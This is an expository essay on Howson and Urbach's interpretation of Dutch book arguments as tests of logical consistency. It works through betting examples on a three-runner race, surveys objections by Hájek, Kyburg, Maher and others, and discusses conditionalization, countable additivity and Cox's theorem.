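# Howson and Urbach's reading of Dutch book arguments as logical consistency

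## The Dutch book argument and the objections to reading it as advice about money

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money for one side whatever happens. The Dutch book argument uses a theorem about such sets to conclude that a rational person's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, a view philosophers call probabilism. The argument goes back to the English philosopher Frank Ramsey, who remarked almost in passing in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability* that a "cunning bettor" could make a book against anyone whose degrees of belief broke those laws. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the idea in the 1930s, and it is now the most famous defence of probabilism. The origin of the name is obscure. One story credits the canny Dutch merchants of the seventeenth century, but the philosopher Hájek calls this speculative in *Dutch Book Arguments*.

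The mathematics is not in serious dispute, but philosophers disagree about what is wrong with a person who could lose in this way. On the prudential reading, the fault is that her beliefs expose her to loss. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach rejected that reading in *Scientific Reasoning: The Bayesian Approach* (first published in 1989). On their consistency reading, a Dutch book reveals a contradiction among her judgments, whether or not she ever bets. The prudential reading comes first here because Howson and Urbach were responding to its problems.

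### Credences, bets and the probability axioms

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, measured from 0 to 1. Credences can be tied to money through a simple bet, in which the buyer pays a price and collects a fixed sum, called the stake, if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. The price divided by the stake is the betting quotient, so a 30-cent price for a bet that pays $1 is a quotient of 0.3. Someone who buys at quotient *q* with stake *S* gains *S* − *qS* if the proposition is true and loses *qS* if it is false. The seller's gains and losses are the reverse.

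In decision theory, utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the person's credence that it will come about. In an exercise from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone with credence 0.8 in rain can pay 70p for a bet that pays £1 if it rains. If her utilities equal her net winnings, buying has an expected utility of 0.8 × 30p − 0.2 × 70p, or 10p, and she should buy. At a price of 80p, buying and selling the bet both have an expected utility of zero for her. Her fair betting quotient is therefore 0.8, the quotient at which she judges that neither side of the bet has an advantage. Dutch book arguments treat a person's credence in a proposition and her fair betting quotient for it as the same number.

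The laws in question are three axioms:

1. No credence is less than 0.
2. The credence in a tautology (a sentence that logic alone makes true) is 1.
3. If *A* and *B* cannot both be true, the credence in "*A* or *B*" is the credence in *A* plus the credence in *B*.

Credences that violate any of these are incoherent.

### A losing book on a three-runner race

Ann, Bea and Cy run a race that exactly one of them must win. A bettor has credence 0.3 that any given runner will win, and 0.7 that one of any given pair will. Her credences that Cy wins and that Ann or Bea wins add up to 1, as they should. But Ann and Bea cannot both win, so by the third axiom her credence that Ann or Bea wins should be the sum of her credences in each, which is 0.6 rather than 0.7.

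She now sells a $1 bet on Ann for 30 cents, sells a $1 bet on Bea for 30 cents, and buys a $1 bet on "Ann or Bea" for 70 cents. Her gains and losses, in cents, are:

| Winner | Bet on Ann, sold at 30 | Bet on Bea, sold at 30 | Bet on "Ann or Bea", bought at 70 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −70 | +30 | +30 | −10 |
| Bea | +30 | −70 | +30 | −10 |
| Cy | +30 | +30 | −70 | −10 |

If Ann or Bea wins, the dollar she owes on one bet is offset by the dollar she collects on another, and if Cy wins, no bet pays. She loses 10 cents in every case, because she took in 60 cents for the bets she sold and paid 70 for the one she bought. Yet each bet was fair by her own credences. Selling the bet on Ann has an expected value of 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 70 = 0 cents, and the same calculation gives zero for buying the bet on the pair.

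The same method works for any numbers. Let her quotients be *p* for Ann, *q* for Bea and *r* for the pair. If *r* is greater than *p* + *q*, she sells the two single bets, buys the pair and loses *r* − (*p* + *q*). If *r* is smaller, she takes the opposite side of all three bets and loses (*p* + *q*) − *r*. The other axioms need only one bet each. Someone with credence 0.9 in a tautology will accept 90 cents for a bet on which she must pay out a dollar. Someone with a credence below 0 in a proposition will pay another person to take a bet on it, and will lose a further dollar if the proposition is true.

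### The theorem and its converse

The Dutch book theorem is the general result that if betting quotients violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss to one side.

The Dutch book theorem alone gives nobody a reason to obey the axioms, because bettors who obey them might be just as exposed to a sure loss. Hájek calls this a "gaping loophole" and offers a parallel: everyone who violates some rule will eventually die, but that is no reason to follow the rule if those who follow it die too. The converse theorem, which John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955, closes this loophole by showing that if betting quotients obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. Kemeny's paper, *Fair bets and inductive probabilities*, showed that the axioms are both necessary and sufficient for a set of betting quotients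 to be fair. He wanted this result because critics had complained that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory of how far evidence confirms a hypothesis rested on unjustified axioms.

Conversely, if quotients obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those quotients can lose in every possible outcome. Each bet has an expected value of zero, and the expected value of the set is the sum of these, so it is also zero. A set that lost in every outcome would have a negative expected value. If the bettor in the race lowered her quotient for "Ann or Bea" to 0.6 and raised her quotient for Cy to 0.4, leaving Ann and Bea at 0.3 each and adjusting the other pairs to match, no choice of stakes could produce a column of losses like the one above.

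Both theorems require the axioms and the definition of a sure loss to use the same sense of "whatever happens". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of betting against "nothing is both red and green all over". This sentence is necessarily true but not a tautology, so a person can satisfy the second axiom as stated above, bet against the sentence, and be certain to lose. Defenders can strengthen the axiom or narrow what counts as a sure loss. Most of the objections start from the fact that the theorems concern bets people actually place and settle, so an incoherent person who never bets loses nothing.

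### The case for the prudential reading

Hájek sets out the usual argument in four steps. A person's credences match her betting prices. If those prices violate the probability axioms, a Dutch book exists. If a Dutch book exists, she is vulnerable to losses whatever happens. Being vulnerable to such losses is irrational.

The Dutch book argument applies beyond gambling because belief is linked to action. Ramsey held that a degree of belief is, roughly, the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it, and he illustrated this with an example that doesn't involve money. A traveller at a crossroads thinks one road is probably right and sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. The further he would walk to ask, the less confident he is. Suppose that being on the right road is worth 60 units more to him than being on the wrong one, and that the longest detour he would accept has a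 disadvantage of 15 units. Ramsey's formula puts his credence at 1 − 15/60, or 0.75. The detour measures his credence as a bet would, though nobody has offered him one. If ordinary choices carry stakes in this way, a flaw that shows up in betting could show up anywhere. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Pettigrew (2020) defends a modern version of this idea, that credences that violate the principles will always guide action badly in some way.

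There are also settings in which incoherence costs money. In forced betting, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed in 1976, a person must post betting quotients and accept bets at them, while an opponent sets the stakes and decides who buys and who sells. In competitive betting, both sides try to maximize their gains. If betting is both forced and competitive, and the opponent makes no mistakes, the bettor in the race will lose money. At stakes of $1 million a bet, her 10-cent loss becomes $100,000, so she would be foolish not to post coherent odds. Few people are in that position, though, and how much follows for everyone else is an open question.

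### Five objections

Most of the objections were in print by 1980. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, lists several of them along with the philosophers who raised them.

(1) There may be no bookie. A guaranteed loss requires someone to take the other side of the bets, and most people rightly believe that nobody nearby is waiting to exploit their credences. Hájek compares the argument to advice against visiting Venice on the ground that only visitors to Venice can die a painful death there. Such a death is possible, but a sensible traveller asks how likely it is. A defender can answer that the bookie need not be cunning, since a fool could sell her the wrong three bets by accident. But this shows only that the loss is possible. To give someone a reason to change her credences, the argument would also need a premise about how common such opponents are, and the laws of probability do not settle that.

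(2) The bettor can keep her credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7 and refuse every bet. She can also refuse selectively, as real people do, by buying only below one price and selling only above a higher one. Suppose she pays at most 25 cents for a bet on Ann or on Bea and demands at least 35 to sell one, while for the pair her limits are 65 and 75. The old trick then earns her at least 5 cents, because she collects at least 70 for the two single bets and pays at most 65 for the pair. In *Subjective probabilities and betting quotients* (1989), Howson conceded that odds at which someone would bet indifferently on either side are hardly plausible in practice, and that without them the argument yields only a theory of upper and lower probabilities, with two numbers for each proposition. He argued that the classic version is still valid in rather idealized circumstances.

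Forcing her to bet removes the option of refusal, but the odds it is wise to post may then differ from the credences it is reasonable to have. Kennedy and Chihara (1979) raised this problem in *The Dutch book argument*. Suppose she must post odds on a sentence that she knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but she doesn't know which. Any quotient strictly between 0 and 1 lets an opponent who does know take her money for certain, so she does better to post 0 or 1 and hope she is right. Her evidence may nonetheless support a credence of 0.5. This seems to me the most damaging reply to the forced-betting defence, because the credence still looks reasonable even though the loss is certain.

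(3) The same credences also allow a guaranteed gain. If she takes the other side of all three bets on the race, buying the bets on Ann and Bea at 30 cents each and selling the bet that one of them will win for 70, she makes 10 cents whoever wins. Hájek calls this a "Czech book". If a possible sure loss counts against incoherence, a possible sure gain should count in its favour.

Hájek also repaired the argument by letting people accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. Coherent bettors can then make sure gains too. Someone with credence one third in each of three runners will buy a $1 bet on each at 30 cents, spending 90 cents to collect a dollar. Only incoherent bettors can still face sure losses, so the symmetry breaks. But the repair restores only a difference in what could happen, and an incoherent person among generous bookies still comes out ahead. A sure loss is also not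 the worst thing that can happen to a gambler. As Hájek observes, losing a penny for certain is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

(4) People do not value money linearly. The Stanford entry describes a man with four dollars who needs two for the bus. He might risk two dollars on either of two bets for the chance of a newspaper to read on the ride, but sensibly refuse to take both because he could end up walking home. His prices for bets then depend on his other bets, and they can violate the third axiom even though nothing is odd about his beliefs. Ramsey had already seen part of this difficulty. He noted that money bets should be small because an extra dollar matters less to a person who has more of them, but that small bets run into people's reluctance "to bother about trifles".

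The natural remedy is to settle the bets in utility, but the usual way to define utilities is through a representation theorem, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility for some credences and utilities. Such a theorem already provides credences that obey the probability laws, and Hájek points out that the Dutch book argument may then be redundant. Even if the bets are settled in utility, one must still assume that bets that are fair individually are also fair together, and that assumption is a problem for Howson and Urbach as well.

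(5) Avoiding a sure loss takes only deductive logic. The philosopher Henry Kyburg pressed this objection and returned to it in a 1990 paper with Fahiem Bacchus and Mariam Thalos. If the bettor sees all three bets on the race together, she can add up the prices, check the payouts for each possible winner, and find that she loses whoever wins, all without consulting her credences. If the offers arrive one at a time, she can keep a list and decline the third. She may still lose on the first two bets, but the loss is no longer certain, and her credences have not changed. So the rule "never accept a set of bets that must lose" is good advice, but she can follow it without being coherent.

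David Christensen made a related point by imagining Bayesian Thought Police who torture anyone whose credences violate the probability axioms. The threat of torture would make coherence prudent, but it would not show that incoherent people had made a mistake in what they believed, which is what probabilists want to establish. Howson came to side with the critics on much of this, and in *Modelling uncertain inference* (2012) he strongly endorsed a good part of Kyburg's case against Dutch book arguments. He also argued that a logical interpretation of probability, which he found in both Ramsey and de Finetti, is less vulnerable to Kyburg's objections.

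## Howson and Urbach's argument that incoherent odds cannot all be fair

A bettor who spots the trap in the race can avoid a loss by declining the third bet, but she still has credences of 0.3 that Ann will win, 0.3 that Bea will win and 0.7 that one of them will win. Howson and Urbach held in *Scientific Reasoning* that something was wrong with those three numbers before anyone offered her a bet. They compared incoherent credences to contradictory beliefs, which cannot all be true even if the person who holds them never suffers for it. In the same way, the bettor's odds cannot all be fair.

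### The argument in steps

1. A person's credence in a proposition is the betting quotient she judges fair, meaning that it gives neither side of the bet an advantage.
2. Bets that are fair one by one are also fair taken together. This is the additivity of fairness.
3. A set of bets that loses money for one side whatever happens gives the other side an advantage, so the set is not fair.
4. If bets at her quotients can form such a set, at least one of those quotients is not fair, although she judges that they all are.
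5. By the Dutch book theorem, incoherent quotients always allow such a set. So incoherent quotients cannot all be fair.

If the bettor in the race were right about all three prices, selling the two single bets and buying the bet on the pair would favour nobody. But that package costs her 10 cents whoever wins, so she is wrong about at least one price. We can't tell which from the argument, because she could remove the conflict by lowering the pair's price to 60 cents, raising Ann's to 40, or raising Ann's and Bea's to 35 each.

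Howson and Urbach treat a credence as a judgment about odds, which separates belief from gambling behaviour. Schulz, in *The Logic and Pragmatics of the Representation and Alteration of Beliefs*, explains that the bets in the 1993 edition of their book are hypothetical. A person names the odds she would consider fair if someone were going to reveal the truth afterwards, but she need not be willing to bet at them. Schulz illustrates the difference with a universal law such as "all ravens are black". A real bet on the law can lose but can never win, because the next raven might be white however many black ones have turned up, so a sensible gambler would pay nothing for it. She may still think the law is probably true, and she can express this through the odds she considers fair in the hypothetical bet.

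Schulz also considers the objection that this proves something only about judgments of odds, not about beliefs in general. He answers on Howson and Urbach's behalf that the odds a person thinks fair depend on how likely she thinks the proposition is. This answer works as long as nothing else affects which odds she thinks fair.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that fairness is additive. Without it, we can conclude only that the three bets lose together, and nothing follows about any individual price. In *A Logic of Induction*, Howson (1997) called the assumption reasonable and added that it is provable if "advantage" means expected value, since the expected values of bets are additive.

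### Fairness and truth

Howson later rebuilt the argument so that no loss appears in it at all. Howson, in *A New Species of Logic*, a chapter of his book *Hume's Problem* (2000), starts from the fact that some bets add up to others. A $1 bet on Ann at 30 cents and a $1 bet on Bea at 30 cents together cost 60 cents and pay a dollar if either of them wins. Whoever holds both therefore holds a bet on "Ann or Bea" at a quotient of 0.6. In general, if *A* and *B* cannot both be true,

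*S*(*a* − *p*) + *S*(*b* − *q*) = *S*((*a* + *b*) − (*p* + *q*)).

Here *S* is the stake, and *p* and *q* are the quotients for *A* and *B*. The value of *a* is 1 if *A* is true and 0 if it is false, and *b* is defined the same way for *B*. The left side is the buyer's gain on the two bets. The right side is her gain on a single bet on "*A* or *B*" at quotient *p* + *q*.

Howson then assumes that when fair bets add up to a bet on some further proposition, the quotient of that bet is fair too. He calls this a closure principle, and it is another form of the additivity of fairness. The bettor is therefore committed to 0.6 as the fair quotient for "Ann or Bea", but she has already said it is 0.7. She has given one proposition two fair quotients, much as a person with contradictory beliefs is committed to calling one statement both true and false.

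Logicians count a set of statements as consistent if there is some way of giving every statement in the language a single truth value, following the truth tables, so that everything in the set comes out true. Howson's definition for betting quotients copies this. A person's quotients are consistent if there is some way of giving every proposition in the language a single quotient, following the general rules of fairness, that agrees with the quotients she already has. The rules of fairness are these:

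- Every quotient lies between 0 and 1, and logical truths get 1 and logical falsehoods 0, since otherwise one side could be sure of a gain.
- A fair bet stays fair if the two sides swap places.
- The closure principle holds.

Howson proves that quotients are consistent in this sense if and only if they satisfy the probability axioms. The equation above gives the main step in one direction, because it forces the fair quotient for "*A* or *B*" to be the sum of the other two. For the opposite direction, suppose the quotients satisfy the axioms. They then extend to a probability for every proposition in the language, and every bet at those probabilities has an expected value of zero. If several such bets add up to a bet on some proposition, that bet also has an expected value of zero, so its quotient must be the probability the proposition already has, and no proposition gets two different quotients.

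In his 1997 paper, Howson had already described the axioms as "sound and complete" for consistency, using immunity to a Dutch book as the test. Logicians use this phrase when a set of formal rules exactly matches the notion it is meant to capture. Here soundness means that every consistent set of quotients obeys the axioms, and completeness means that every set that obeys them is consistent. The 2000 version also covers infinite lists of propositions, which requires the closure principle to hold for infinitely many bets at once, and this is less obvious than it is for three.

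This emphasis grew over time. The third edition of *Scientific Reasoning* (2006) presents the probability calculus itself as a kind of logic. But Howson had written in 2000 that no fact determines which theories deserve to be called logic, and that the label is justified only if it helps explain things. The argument therefore depends on the rules of fairness. It is open to dispute whether two fair bets are fair together, though nobody doubts that two true statements are true together.

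Completeness explains why the axioms leave so much open. Someone who gives Ann, Bea and Cy a third each and someone who gives Ann 0.98 and the others 0.01 each are both consistent, whatever the runners' records. Howson accepted this even for extreme cases. In 1997 he answered the complaint that a Bayesian can consistently doubt that a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, despite overwhelming evidence, by saying that the Bayesian is "guilty as charged". Deductive logic doesn't determine which premises to start from either, and he thought no rival theory had produced a sound rule for choosing them.

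Howson claimed that the consistency reading also helps with a puzzle Abner Shimony raised in 1955. A person whose credence in some possible event is 0 will judge it fair to give away a $1 bet on that event for nothing. She cannot gain and might lose a dollar, yet the axioms permit the bet because the loss is not certain. If the axioms were meant to protect her money, they should arguably forbid such bets too. But then every possible event would need a credence above 0, which would rule out the continuous distributions that statisticians routinely use. Howson argued that on the consistency reading the axioms are already complete without this extra rule, so nobody has to choose between the axioms with it and the axioms without it. A critic could still object that a bet one side may lose and can never win is plainly unfair, and that the axioms should include a rule against it. Howson would have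 to reply that the bet's expected value is zero by the person's own credences.

### Replies to the pragmatic objections

The argument doesn't require a cunning bookie or anyone to place a bet, because the bets are a thought experiment for finding out whether a set of judgments can all be correct. Howson said in 1997 that people are usually in no danger of facing the bettor's situation, and that many of the propositions they have opinions about won't be settled in their lifetimes.

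For the same reason, refusing to bet doesn't help. A bettor who turns down every offer still thinks that 30, 30 and 70 cents are fair prices. Kyburg's objection doesn't defend her credences either, because she can see that the three prices conflict from the same sums that lead her to refuse the third bet.

Selective refusal is harder to deal with. Someone who buys at one price and sells only at a higher one may have no single price she considers fair, in which case the argument has no fair quotient to apply to. In *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, Howson (1993) granted that the assumption of a unique fair quotient is "almost certainly false outside rather narrow betting situations". He thought upper and lower probabilities would be more realistic, but he limited his argument to people with exact credences.

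The consistency reading can deal with the "Czech book", the set of bets that guarantees the incoherent bettor a gain, because Howson's definition of consistency in the 1993 paper excludes sure gains as well as sure losses. If the bettor can make 10 cents whoever wins, the prices favoured her, which is no fairer than favouring her opponent. The amount doesn't matter, since even a sure loss of a penny means that the odds were not all fair.

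Kennedy and Chihara's sentence is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, so Howson's rules give it a fair quotient of 1 or 0, and a credence of 0.5 in it is inconsistent, however reasonable it looks. Howson (2007), in *Logic with numbers*, accepts this consequence but denies that it is a criticism. He offers his theory as a free-standing logic, not a theory of rationality, and concludes that it is immune to the charge of "logical omniscience", the complaint that probabilists expect people to know every logical truth. There is a precedent in deductive logic. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on axioms that turned out to be inconsistent, but he was hardly irrational to have believed them.

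This reply does not by itself show that a rational person's credences are coherent, which is what probabilists wanted to show. That would take a further argument that a rational person always avoids inconsistent odds, and by 2007 Howson was not offering one.

Some bettors value a second dollar less than the first. Howson and Urbach tried to keep this from affecting their argument by defining a fair bet as one that favors neither side, whatever the money is worth to the people betting. Their critics strongly questioned whether fairness can be defined independently of what the money is worth to them.

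### Odds that change over time

Many Bayesians wanted to use Dutch books to prove not only the three axioms but also conditionalization, the rule that when a person learns *B*, and nothing more, her new credence in *A* should equal her old credence in *A* given *B*. Her credence in *A* given *B*, written P(*A*|*B*), is her fair quotient for a conditional bet on *A*, which is void, with the money returned, if *B* is false. In 1973 Paul Teller published a Dutch book against people who plan to break the rule, and credited the idea to David Lewis.

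Suppose that Ann runs well on wet ground. A bettor's credence that it will rain before the race is 0.5, and her credence that Ann will win given rain is 0.8. But she plans to adopt a credence of only 0.5 in Ann if it does rain. She makes three bets:

- Today she buys a $1 conditional bet on Ann given rain for 80 cents.
- Today she also buys a bet that pays 30 cents if it rains. Her credence in rain is 0.5, so her fair price is 15 cents.
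- If it rains, she then sells a $1 bet on Ann for 50 cents, her new fair price.

Her gains and losses, in cents, are:

| What happens | Conditional bet on Ann, bought at 80 | Bet on rain, bought at 15 | Bet on Ann, sold at 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rain | 0 | −15 | not made | −15 |
| Rain, and Ann wins | +20 | +15 | −50 | −15 |
| Rain, and Ann loses | −80 | +15 | +50 | −15 |

She loses 15 cents in every case. In general the loss is P(*B*) multiplied by the gap between P(*A*|*B*) and the planned new credence, here 0.5 × 0.3. If the planned credence is higher than P(*A*|*B*), reversing all the bets produces the loss.

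Lewis and Teller's strategy works only against someone who has settled in advance on a rule for updating her credences, because the bookie has to know what she will do if, say, it rains. Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that if a person simply adopts new coherent credences after learning something, no bookie can make a Dutch book against her, whatever those credences are.

Howson rejected this result, on grounds he credited to Christensen. A Dutch book proves inconsistency only if the person holds all the quotients fair at the same time. Today the bettor thinks 80 cents is the fair price for Ann given rain. Tomorrow, if it rains, she will think 50 cents is fair instead. She never holds both prices fair at the same time, so the additivity of fairness never applies to the whole set of bets. Someone who believes *A* today and not-*A* tomorrow has changed her mind without contradicting herself,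 and so has the bettor. Howson agreed that she would be foolish to make all three bets. He compared it to advertising a willingness to bet on one proposition at two different rates, which loses money but does not show that anything is wrong with anyone's beliefs.

In his counterexample, a person is certain of some proposition *A*, perhaps that she was born in Leeds, so P(*A*) = 1. She also has reason to think she is developing a brain lesion that will make her doubt what she is now sure of. Let *B* be the proposition that tomorrow her credence in *A* will be 0.6, and suppose that P(*B*) = 0.1. Since she is certain of *A*, the axioms require that P(*A*|*B*) = 1. If *B* comes true and she learns this by introspection, conditionalization requires her credence in *A* to be 1. But she has just learned that it is 0.6, so she cannot follow the rule without contradicting herself.

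Lewis and Teller's strategy would cost her 0.1 × 0.4, or 4 cents on $1 bets, even though she has reasoned correctly at every point. Howson rejected as irrelevant the objection that brain damage is not a way of learning and that the rule was never meant for it, because the bets penalize her today, while she is well, for expecting that she may later become unreasonable. The example shows that a planned breach of conditionalization need not be inconsistent. But for healthy people who plan to break the rule, such as the bettor in the rain, Howson has to rely on his more general point about odds held at different times.

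The same example counts against the Reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen defended in 1984. The principle says that a person's credence in *A* now, given that her future credence in *A* will be *r*, should be *r*. The woman with the suspected lesion violates it, because her credence in *A* given a future credence of 0.6 is 1. Van Fraassen supported the principle by showing that Lewis and Teller's strategy can be used against anyone who violates it. Howson replied that calling violators inconsistent for that reason assumes what is in dispute. He kept only the version about a single time, which says that a person's credence in *A*, given that her present credence in *A* is *r*, should be *r*. Mahtani reaches a similar conclusion in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, but defines incoherence differently. For Mahtani, a person is incoherent if she would accept as fair a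 set of bets that loses under any interpretation of the claims involved. The Dutch book arguments for the axioms show incoherence in this sense and the one for Reflection does not, but Mahtani leaves open whether the one for conditionalization does.

Howson kept a restricted form of conditionalization, which he derived from the axioms. If it rains, the bettor's credence in rain becomes 1. If she still thinks 0.8 is the fair quotient for Ann given rain, her credence in Ann must now be 0.8, because any other value would be incoherent at that moment. She can consistently hold 0.5 only if the rain has also changed her mind about Ann's chances on wet ground. Modus ponens, the inference from "if *A* then *B*" and *A* to *B*, has the same limitation. Someone sure that Cy will lose may accept "if Cy wins, I'm the Queen of Sheba". If Cy wins, she should give up the conditional rather than conclude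 that she is the Queen of Sheba.

Howson's tone hardened over the years, though the mathematics stayed the same. In the 1993 paper he was glad to keep conditionalization as part of "a programme for an idealised inference machine". By 1997 he argued that Bayesians have no updating rules except those the axioms imply, and in 2000 he wrote of "the spurious rule of conditionalization". He extended this verdict to Richard Jeffrey's more general rule, which covers experiences that make a proposition more likely without making it certain.

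Giving up updating rules loses something, although Howson said that nothing valuable is lost. A scientist might say before an experiment that a positive result would raise her credence in a theory to 0.8, then see the positive result and settle on 0.5. She is consistent both before and after the experiment, as long as she also revises what she thinks the result shows. Many people would still want to know why she changed her mind, but on the consistency reading she doesn't need a reason.

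## What the critics say is missing, and Howson's replies

Howson let people change their odds without a reason, but he kept the claim that incoherent odds held at the same time cannot all be fair. He and Urbach called a bet fair when it gives neither side an advantage. In *Depragmatized Dutch Book Arguments* (1997), the philosopher Patrick Maher argued that no meaning of "advantage" makes their argument work.

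### What counts as an advantage

Howson and Urbach wanted to explain credences in terms of fair bets. Saying that a bet gives a side an advantage when its expected value for that side is above zero would make this explanation circular, because expected values are averages weighted by credences.

The circularity also undermines Howson's proof that fairness is additive. The bettor in the race has a credence of 0.3 in each runner and 0.7 in each pair. Each of her three bets has an expected value of zero, so their expected values sum to zero. But the package loses 10 cents whoever wins, so its expected value, weighting the three outcomes by her credences, is 3 × 0.3 × (−10), or −9 cents. The two totals differ because her credences aren't additive. The proof therefore works only for people who already obey the third axiom, which the argument was supposed to give them a reason to obey.

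In the ordinary sense, a bet is to someone's advantage if it improves her position, and that depends on its size. Suppose a woman has $20,000, and doubling her wealth is worth the same to her however much she starts with. Betting $10 on heads at even odds is then about as bad for her as losing a quarter of a cent, while betting $10,000 is as bad as losing about $2,680. She would be worse off on either side of the larger bet, and no other odds would make both sides neutral for her. Howson wrote in 1993 that a fair quotient is usually taken to equalize the advantage "whatever the stake". By that standard she has no fair quotient for heads, although her credence in heads is 0.5.

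Measuring gains in utility would deal with the size of the bet. But, as Hájek also noted, defining utilities by a representation theorem may make the Dutch book redundant. Susan Vineberg sides with Maher in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Howson and Urbach assume that people evaluate bets, and she doubts that anyone can explain a fair bet without appealing to preference and utility.

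Howson did not accept that subjective probability had to be based on utility theory. In *Logic with numbers*, he acknowledged that many people regard utility theory as the only rigorous foundation, and that even de Finetti thought the betting approach was only a good approximation to it. Howson instead lays down rules for fair quotients without first defining them, much as a geometer can lay down axioms for points and lines. This avoids Maher's objection to each definition of "advantage", but the rules then need their own support, and the rule about combining bets is the hardest to support.

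### Why fair bets should make a fair set

Maher objected that the additivity of fairness does not follow from the argument's other two premises, which are that each proposition has a single fair quotient, equal to the person's credence, and that bets certain to lose are not fair. Even without additivity, the single-quotient premise rules out some combinations of credences. A bet on a proposition at quotient *p* is the same as a bet against its negation at 1 − *p*, since both gain 1 − *p* if the proposition is true and lose *p* if it is false, for each dollar of stake. So if 0.6 is fair for a proposition, 0.4 must be fair for its negation. Mahtani describes a man called Alan, whose credence is 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all of them are. His second credence makes 0.5 a fair quotient for the first proposition, which already has 0.6, so his credences violate the single-quotient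 premise.

The bettor in the race, by contrast, has quotients of 0.3 for each runner, 0.7 for each pair, 1 for someone winning and 0 for nobody winning. Every proposition about the winner has exactly one quotient, and the quotients for a proposition and its negation sum to 1. No single bet at these prices is certain to lose, but the set of three is, so the set is unfair. Without additivity, she can still say that each bet is fair and the set is not, just as a diner may be able to afford each dish on a menu but not the whole meal.

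She may even have a good reason to say this. Suppose the stakes are $1 million. After selling the bets on Ann and Bea, she holds $600,000 and owes $1 million if either of them wins, so she stands to lose $400,000 or gain $600,000. Buying the bet on the pair for $700,000 turns this into a certain loss of $100,000. If she could survive losing $100,000 but not $400,000, the third bet acts as insurance, and she may sensibly pay more for it than she would pay for it on its own. Frederic Schick had argued in 1986 that people need not value a set of bets at the sum of what they would pay for each.

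Howson could answer that fairness has nothing to do with what a bet is worth to a particular person. This would answer the insurance example, but it would also remove the most familiar reason for thinking that fair bets add up to a fair bet, which is that the values of small sums of money add up. In the 1993 paper, Howson relied on "a plausible additivity assumption" without further argument.

Howson was more forthcoming in *De Finetti, Countable Additivity, Consistency and Coherence* (2008), where he conceded that a Dutch book has no bearing on consistency without the additivity assumption and is redundant with it. In the race, adding the bettor's prices for Ann and Bea already shows the conflict over the pair, before anyone calculates her loss. This is a large concession, because the guaranteed loss had been the whole content of the theorem, and now it only illustrates a contradiction that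 the additivity assumption produces anyway.

The 2008 paper also describes a case in which a guaranteed loss reveals no contradiction. De Finetti imagined a lottery with a ticket for every positive whole number, in which no ticket is favoured. A person must have credence 0 in each ticket winning, because any positive credence, repeated often enough, would add up to more than 1. But her credence that some ticket will win is 1. Her credences obey the three axioms, since the third axiom covers two propositions at a time and so extends only to finite lists. They violate countable additivity, a stronger rule that extends the third axiom to infinite lists, because an infinite sum of zeros is 0.

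At a quotient of 0, she judges it fair to give away a $1 bet on any ticket. She may well lose nothing by giving away bets on a million tickets, but if she gives away bets on all of them, she loses a dollar whichever ticket wins. Howson judged that she would be imprudent to do this but that her credences are consistent. He now took the additivity of fairness to cover only finite sets of bets, so it does not imply that the infinite set is fair. He had treated losses from odds held at different times in much the same way.

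Urbach's obituary for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS), *Colin Howson (1945-2020)*, describes a paper that Howson submitted shortly before he died, in which he again supported a rule that prohibits the lottery. His closure principle had also prohibited it in 2000, because it covered infinite sets of bets. The later rule comes from the mathematician Lester Dubins and is weaker than countable additivity. Dubins had shown that rejecting countable additivity leads to paradoxes. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a number came from de Finetti's lottery or from counting coin tosses up to the first head. Every number has some chance of coming from the coin, but she gives it a credence of 0 of coming from the lottery. So whatever number she hears, her credence that it came from the coin, given that number, is 1. She can work this out beforehand, yet her credence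 in the coin is still 0.5.

According to BSPS, Howson thought that a desirable closure principle gave Dubins's rule powerful independent support. The bets and the certain loss were the same in 2000, in 2008 and at the end of his life, but his verdict on the lottery changed because he changed his mind about which closure principle to accept. It is therefore hard to argue that the losses were ever his evidence for inconsistency.

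In 2008 he had looked for a foundation that did not involve bets, and turned to the work of the American physicist Richard Cox. In 1946 Cox started with numbers that measure how plausible propositions are, and made two main assumptions about them:

- The plausibility of not-*A* depends only on the plausibility of *A*.
- The plausibility of "*A* and *B*" depends only on the plausibility of *A* and the plausibility of *B* given *A*.

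Cox proved that, under some technical conditions, such as that small changes in one number do not make another jump, one can always rescale the numbers so that they obey the laws of probability for finite lists. His proof does not require anyone to value anything or to decide whether two fair bets are fair together.

The rescaling is a weakness, however, if the aim is to show what is wrong with the bettor in the race. If we rescale her credences so that 0.3 becomes one third and 0.7 becomes two thirds, leaving 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged, they form an ordinary probability distribution over three evenly matched runners. A credence of 0.5 in Ann, given that Ann or Bea wins, would also fit this distribution. So her original numbers can satisfy Cox's assumptions. They are wrong only as prices for bets, and we need to know how fair bets combine to explain why. Cox's theorem gives Howson a reason to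 represent beliefs by probabilities, but it doesn't show that 30, 30 and 70 cents cannot all be fair prices.

### Whether a credence is a judgment about odds

Even if fair odds must be coherent, credences must be coherent for the same reason only if having a credence means judging certain odds to be fair. Vineberg denied that having a credence means this in *The Notion of Consistency for Partial Belief* (2001) and again in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone may be surer of rain than of snow without having the concept of a fair bet. She may also have a credence and reject the matching odds. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so the fair betting quotient is either 1 or 0. Someone who has no idea which it is may have a credence of 0.5 in the conjecture while knowing that 0.5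 is not the fair quotient.

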